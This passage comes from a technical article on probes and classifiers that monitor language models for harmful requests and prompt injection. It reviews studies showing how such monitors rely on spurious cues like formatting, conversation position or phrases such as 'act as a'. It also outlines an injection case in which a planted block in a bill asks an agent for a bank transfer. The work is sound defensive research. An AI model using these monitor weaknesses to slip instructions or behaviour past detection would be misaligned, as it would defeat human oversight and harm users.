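Both effects are larger when the classes overlap more. The fall in recall in the first two rows comes only from the threshold, so lowering the threshold would reverse it. The fall in AUROC comes from having 250 positives instead of 5,000, and changing the threshold would not reverse it. Ghosh and colleagues' scores reflect both effects, so a different threshold might have removed part of the 70 percent drop.

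### Moving the threshold or improving the ranking

Moving a threshold exchanges one kind of error for another. For the concept probe in the message example, again with bell-shaped scores of equal spread, the options are:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | False alarms on biology | False alarms on other topics | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 2,715 | 337 | 3% |
| As before | 90 | 495 | 9 | 15% |
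| High | 64 | 50 | 0 | 56% |
| Very high | 36 | 5 | 0 | 88% |

The AUROC is 0.998 in every row, but at 88 percent precision the probe misses 64 of the 100 harmful requests.

Giving positives more weight in training, or equivalently copying them several times, has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. In logistic regression it mainly raises the bias *b*, although with limited data it can also change the probe's direction somewhat. It adds no information about how harmful requests differ from other questions about biology.

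The same is true of correcting the probe's probabilities for prevalence. If a probe trained on balanced data gives a message a probability of 0.90, the odds are 9 to 1. In a stream where one message in 1,000 is harmful, we multiply those odds by 1/999, which gives a probability of about 0.9 percent. This figure is more realistic if the probe's probabilities were accurate to begin with and the negatives are of the same kinds. But the correction subtracts the same 6.9 from every score *s*, so the order of the messages does not change.

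Better ranking requires new information, such as more real positives. If the separation between harmful requests and other biology messages rose from 2.9 to 4, the probe could still catch 90 of the 100 requests, with about 32 false alarms on biology instead of 495. Precision would then be 68 percent, even if the nine off-topic false alarms remained.

Synthetic positives can also add information, because the model that writes them has already learned something about the concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim used spam written by GPT-4o-mini to double the number of positives, which helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance got worse, and some of the generated emails were very similar to one another.

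A second classifier that checks only the flagged messages can also raise precision. Of the 594 messages that the concept probe flags, 15 percent are harmful, a much less extreme imbalance than in the full set of messages. If the second classifier kept 90 percent of the harmful messages and 5 percent of the others, 81 harmful messages and about 25 false alarms would remain, a precision of 76 percent. This assumes that its mistakes are independent of the probe's. If the harmless messages that the probe scores highly also tend to score highly on the second classifier, it will remove fewer of the false alarms.

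## Experiments that change the negatives, the concept or the probe

Giving a probe new information can show what it was missing. If new training examples close a performance gap while the activations stay the same, the activations probably already contained the distinction. This doesn't follow if the test texts share a source with the new examples, because the probe may only have replaced one misleading cue with another.

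### What prompt-injection probes learn from ordinary negatives

AI agents read emails, files and web pages on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in this material to make the agent do something the user never asked for. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes for detecting such instructions, using six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The agents worked in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, office workspace, Slack and travel booking applications.

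The positives for such a probe are usually moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negatives are usually other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath tested how much this matters by training a classifier on seven numbers that don't come from the model's activations, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest document. On new tasks in the same applications, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

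They then built a harder test in which all the examples come from the same moment of the same task. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file that contains it.

| Test case | What the file contains | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The bill, with a formatted block in the user's name that asks for a bank transfer | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The bill, with the same request but no block | Yes |
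| Clean twin | The bill alone | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The bill, with the same block around a notice that a meeting has moved | No |
| Harmless instruction | The bill, with a sentence asking a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

At a threshold of 0.5, the median probe flagged 80 percent of the clean twins, 98 percent of the look-alikes and 90 percent of the harmless instructions. It had learned to respond to the point in the conversation and to any text that reads like an instruction. It had also learned something about the injection itself, since its AUROC for separating attacks from their clean twins was 0.87.

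### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath next added clean twins, look-alikes and other moments from conversations without an attack to the training negatives. They also added plain-text attacks to the positives so that the formatting would not reveal the label. The additions were small. Each model's training set started with about 17,000 to 24,000 moments and gained only about 500 look-alikes.

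The table compares the same logistic regression classifier with and without the additions. For the "new" columns, the probe was trained on two of the four applications and tested on the other two. All figures are medians over the six models.

| | Familiar applications, ordinary data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, ordinary data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
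| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| AUROC, attacks against clean twins | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Attacks caught when 5% of clean twins are flagged | 69% | 96% | 60% | 70% |

Only the training data changed, so it caused most of the false alarms in familiar applications. The AUROC on the usual, easier test was about 1.00 with either training set, while the AUROC on the harder test rose, which shrank the gap between the two from 0.08 to 0.02.

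Adding one kind of negative at a time showed that each kind mainly reduces false alarms on examples of that kind. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on clean twins from 57 to 22 percent, but on look-alikes only from 96 to 89 percent. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96 to 12 percent and on clean twins from 57 to 37 percent. Adding an equal number of attack-free moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding clean twins, so the benefit did not come simply from having more negatives.

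The matched probe also raises fewer false alarms on new applications, but much of that drop comes from lower scores overall, and the probe flags far fewer plain-text attacks too. It is hardly better than before at ranking attacks above their clean twins. When the threshold is set to flag 5 percent of clean twins, Gemma-4-31B is the only one of the six models whose probe catches many more attacks (82 percent instead of 49).

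The improvement on look-alikes seems to carry over to new applications. Kale and Vishwanath also set a threshold that flags 1 percent of normal documents in the training applications. In the new applications, the matched probe flagged 82 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent and 12 percent of the look-alikes at that threshold. The same classifier trained on ordinary data flagged 69 percent of those attacks and 29 percent of the look-alikes.

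AgentDojo may make the probe's task too easy in familiar applications. It uses a single attacker account in each application, so a probe could learn to recognise a particular bank account number. The new applications share no such details with the training data.

It is also unclear what the matched probe detects. A simple text filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest document, trained on the same matched data, separated attacks from clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99 in both familiar and new applications. So the probe could succeed against clean twins even if the model didn't represent the idea of an injected request. Activations seem to help more when the formatting is missing. For plain-text attacks in new applications, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 and the filter's was 0.78.

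Matched training can also make a probe miss more positives. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on each new application's own normal traffic, the usual probe caught 87 percent of the successful attacks and the matched probe caught 74 percent. That threshold is strict enough to exclude most clean twins already, so the usual probe's extra cues do little harm and may help. The two-axis example has the same trade-off, because a probe that ignores the topic misses more positives.

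### Pairs with the same structure

Abdelwahab and colleagues designed their training data so that positives and negatives would have the same form. They used 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each of four concepts (ambition, envy, democracy and investigation), GPT-4o wrote pairs of texts that copied a template's sentence structure, one showing the concept and one not. In one pair for ambition, the positive begins "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and the negative begins "I need the followers to see this".

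The researchers removed pairs that named the concept or used an obvious synonym. They then had GPT-4o label every text again with a second prompt, and kept only pairs whose two texts received different labels. For ambition, these labels matched human judgments on 98 percent of 360 texts, after the researchers had set aside texts on which the human annotators were unsure or divided.

Probes for ambition that read the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B were 91 percent accurate at layer 15 and 92 percent accurate at layer 32, the last layer. Probes on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B were 89 to 91 percent accurate at comparable layers. With randomised training labels, accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

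However, a probe that read the average over all tokens was already 87 percent accurate at layer 0. No attention step has happened at that layer, so each token's vector depends only on the token itself, and the average contains little more than which words the text uses. Matching the sentence structure had removed grammar as a cue but left word choice. A text about ambition can avoid "ambitious" and "aspire" and still contain "milestone" or "goal". If scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, 87 percent accuracy corresponds to a *D* of about 2.3 and 91 percent to about 2.7, so most of the separation was available from the words alone.

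Abdelwahab and colleagues argue from a test on longer texts that the model does more than collect words. They had GPT-4o write stories of 32 sentences in which only two sentences implied ambition. Averaged over 50 stories, the output of a probe on the latest token rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. A probe on the running average of all activations so far did not show this pattern, but that average includes every earlier sentence, which would dilute any signal. An average over the current sentence alone, taken at layer 0, would be a fairer comparison.

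They also tested smaller probes that kept only the directions in which activations vary most. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 78 percent with 40 directions, 80 percent with 80 and 91 percent with all 4,096. Part of the distinction must therefore lie in directions with relatively little variance.

The 91 percent may also overstate how well the probe would do on texts from other sources. GPT-4o wrote the training and test texts from the same two prompts, one for positives and one for negatives. If it tends to make ambition obvious in a particular way, the probe can learn that pattern and score well on the test set.

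This experiment also does not test a distinction between neighbouring concepts. The prompt for negatives specified texts with no connection to ambition, not even its opposite. A probe that succeeds on them could still confuse ambition with determination or envy. Running the ambition probe on the envy texts would be an easy way to check this, since people in both sets of texts want something they do not have.

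### Replacing a category with a combination of elements

Another option is to change the concept the probe has to detect. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) breaks kinds of misuse into 23 elements, such as making threats, discussing taxes, mentioning payment tools and telling the user to click on something. Rules then combine these elements. The rule for tax scams requires both threats and taxation. The rule for racist content requires the model to be creating content about ethnic identity that includes threats or hate speech.

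To collect training data, they had GPT-4.1 write short texts for each element. They asked the monitored model (Mistral-7B in most tests) to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded the output of its attention steps. They trained a small recurrent network on these outputs to predict which elements are present at each token. An element counts towards a rule if it appears anywhere in the conversation.

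Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse. For each kind, they generated 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects, such as questions about an ethnic group's history and culture. For comparison, they trained a classifier to recognise the nine kinds of misuse directly from the same type of activation. The classifier flagged 7 percent of the harmless conversations on average, but 35 percent of those related to phishing and 12 percent of those related to election propaganda. GAVEL flagged none for most kinds of misuse and at most 2 percent for the others.

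This comparison does not show that a classifier for a whole category must raise more false alarms, because Rozenfeld and colleagues trained theirs only on harmful conversations. It learned to distinguish phishing from romance scams and database attacks, but its training data included no harmless emails with links, so its negatives were in effect off-topic. A classifier for the same nine categories that also trained on related harmless conversations might have done much better.

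The harmless conversations may also be fairly easy to recognise. When asked to identify misuse without GAVEL's rules, GPT-4 flagged at most 1 percent of them for any one kind of misuse. GAVEL's results are not fully consistent. Its false positive rate for online shopping scams is 0, 4 or 14 percent in different experiments with the same model.

The order reversed on UltraChat, a separate, general collection of chatbot conversations, where GAVEL flagged 8.8 percent of dialogues and the category classifier flagged 3 percent. One possible reason is that GAVEL checks nine rules at once, and a long conversation gives each rule many chances to be met. If each rule fired independently on 1 percent of harmless conversations, 8.6 percent of them would set off at least one rule.

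Most of GAVEL's elements are narrow only in that they are precisely defined, and they are far apart in meaning. Telling threats from taxation, for example, is more like telling computer science from Shakespeare than telling fear from nervousness. GAVEL's low false alarm rate on related conversations is therefore consistent with the claim that narrow concepts are harder to detect.

Some of the elements are similar, such as telling the user to send something and telling the user to give something. The rules mostly join these with "or", so confusing them usually doesn't change the result. For example, the rule for online shopping scams accepts any of seven kinds of instruction to the user.

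Combining elements therefore replaces one fine-grained distinction with several broader ones. How much this helps depends on which elements a conversation contains. If the taxation and threat detectors each fire by mistake in 10 percent of conversations, independently, the tax scam rule flags only 1 percent of conversations that involve neither. In harmless conversations about taxes, the taxation detector correctly fires, so the rule has the same false positive rate as the threat detector, 10 percent. The rule works well there only if threats are easy to distinguish from, say, an accountant's warning about late fees.

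### Asking the model to classify before reading the activation

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) changed the activation itself by adding a short instruction after the user's message. They trained probes on the activation at the end of that instruction. In one version, they asked the model to say whether the input was malicious or benign. In another, they asked it to choose between classes called "A" and "B", without explaining what these meant. In a third, they only asked it to read the message carefully.

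The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The malicious examples came from nine datasets, and each test used a dataset that the probe was not trained on. The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with no added instruction.

| Added instruction | AUROC: Llama | AUROC: Qwen | AUROC: Gemma | Recall at a 1% false positive rate: Llama | Recall: Qwen | Recall: Gemma |
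|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Asking for a classification improved AUROC about as much with meaningless classes as with real ones. However, naming the real classes improved recall at the strict threshold, at least for Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin caution that this measure is noisy, but for both models it was higher with the real classes than with "A" and "B" on all nine datasets.

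In Gemma, the added text seems to make different attacks look more alike. The malicious-minus-benign directions calculated for each source of attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 without an instruction and 0.90 with a classification instruction. With the instruction, a direction calculated from the other sources also separated a new source from benign text much better, and AUROC rose from 0.74 to about 0.93. Greater similarity can't fully explain why the probes improved, because in Llama such a direction already reached 0.93 without an instruction, and Llama's probes improved at least as much as Gemma's.

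The wording mattered less for probes that pool over all tokens. Averaged over the three models and four pooling methods at the main layer, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised AUROC by 1.7 points, and an irrelevant sentence about the ocean raised it by about 1.5. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than the request to classify, perhaps from giving the model more tokens in which to process the message.

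These results appear to conflict with those of Ponde and colleagues, who found that adding a classification instruction did not improve the separation between hate and non-hate tweets. But Ponde and colleagues put the instruction before the text and averaged activations over the text's own tokens, whereas David and Fomin put it after the text and read activations at the point where the model is about to answer. Ponde and colleagues' overlap measures could also have missed an improvement along a single direction.

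The most important difference is that the non-hate tweets were on the same topic as the hateful ones, whereas David and Fomin's benign examples came largely from ordinary chat and instruction datasets. Their experiment shows that a classification instruction can help a probe recognise unfamiliar attacks among mostly off-topic text, but not whether it would help a probe tell an attack from a harmless security question, or fear from nervousness.

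### Hard negatives that work only on similar prompts

Fixed activations and a linear probe both limit what new training data can achieve. Fine-tuning removes these limits because it changes the whole network. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, to detect prompt injection from text. They then tested the detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a chatbot).

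They had written 600 of these prompts themselves, following fixed guidelines, and taken the other 872 from three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. The detectors flagged between a third and a half of the harmless prompts, although their F1 on ordinary test data was above 0.98. Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the 27,093 training examples and retrained the detectors with five random seeds.

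| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, prompts written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, prompts from outside sources | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, prompts written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, prompts from outside sources | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The added examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in a similar way. On prompts from outside sources, they made no difference for DeBERTa. DistilBERT had a smaller drop in false alarms on these prompts, which could be due to chance differences between training runs. Increasing the added examples from 100 to 419 did not help with the outside prompts either.

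Moving the threshold can't solve the problem, because the detectors often give harmless prompts high scores. DeBERTa gave 32 percent of all the harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9. Even with the best threshold for each training run that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, its false positive rate on the outside prompts averaged 22.6 percent.

Shire and Kim traced part of the problem to the form of the prompts. DeBERTa flagged 59 percent of outside prompts with phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", but only 25 percent of outside prompts without them. The source of a prompt still made a difference when they controlled for these phrases. They did not try adding harmless prompts that resembled the outside ones, so we don't know whether such negatives would have worked.

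Since these detectors could adapt their internal representations, their errors are not due to the limits of a linear probe. The abrupt improvement on similar prompts suggests that the training data caused them. However, models this small may be unable to represent the difference between using an instruction and discussing one in some kinds of text.

### Which improvements carry over

The table shows results on familiar data next to the closest available results on other data. The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

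| Change | Familiar kind of data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Matched negatives: look-alikes flagged | 95% → 11% | New applications: 81% → 10% |
| Elements and rules instead of categories: harmless conversations flagged | 7% → under 1% | UltraChat: 3% → 8.8% |
| Hard negatives for DeBERTa: harmless prompts flagged | 48.1% → 0.1% | Outside prompts: 31.4% → 31.0% |
| Request to classify as malicious or benign: AUROC | Not tested | New datasets: +0.6 to +3.8 points |

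The look-alikes in Kale and Vishwanath's new applications are a special case, because they still use the formatted block from the training data. When the harmless notices came with other markers that attackers use, such as "TODO:", the matched probe flagged 49 percent of them in familiar applications, compared with 92 percent for the probe trained on ordinary data. The matched probe had mostly learned to ignore one format, and only partly learned what makes a request an attack.

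Adding a third axis to the two-axis example reproduces this pattern. Suppose two cues, such as a format and a phrase, are each 4 units stronger in positives than in ordinary negatives, while the concept differs by 2. Training against negatives that share the format reduces the format's weight to zero, but the probe still relies on the phrase and flags 91 percent of harmless texts that contain it. Each set of matched negatives removes the probe's reliance only on the cues that set covers. If Shire and Kim's added prompts covered security vocabulary but few phrases like "act as a", that would explain why adding them helped so little with outside prompts.

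More variety in the training data helps only if it covers the relevant cues. When Kale and Vishwanath also trained on three applications instead of two, the AUROC between attacks and clean twins in the remaining application changed by at most 0.04 and fell more often than it rose. As a next step, they suggest including a wider range of attack formats among the harmless examples, which might help more.

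Two kinds of improvement work without covering every cue. Segment-level training, which He and colleagues used for biology and chemistry requests, keeps a few alarming words from determining the score. A classification instruction changes the activations the probe reads, and it helped on datasets from sources the probe had never seen. That gain suggests that some of the difficulty depends on which activation the probe reads, since the same model produces a more readable activation when asked to classify. But the gain is small for Qwen, whose probes already had an average AUROC of 0.94 without the instruction.
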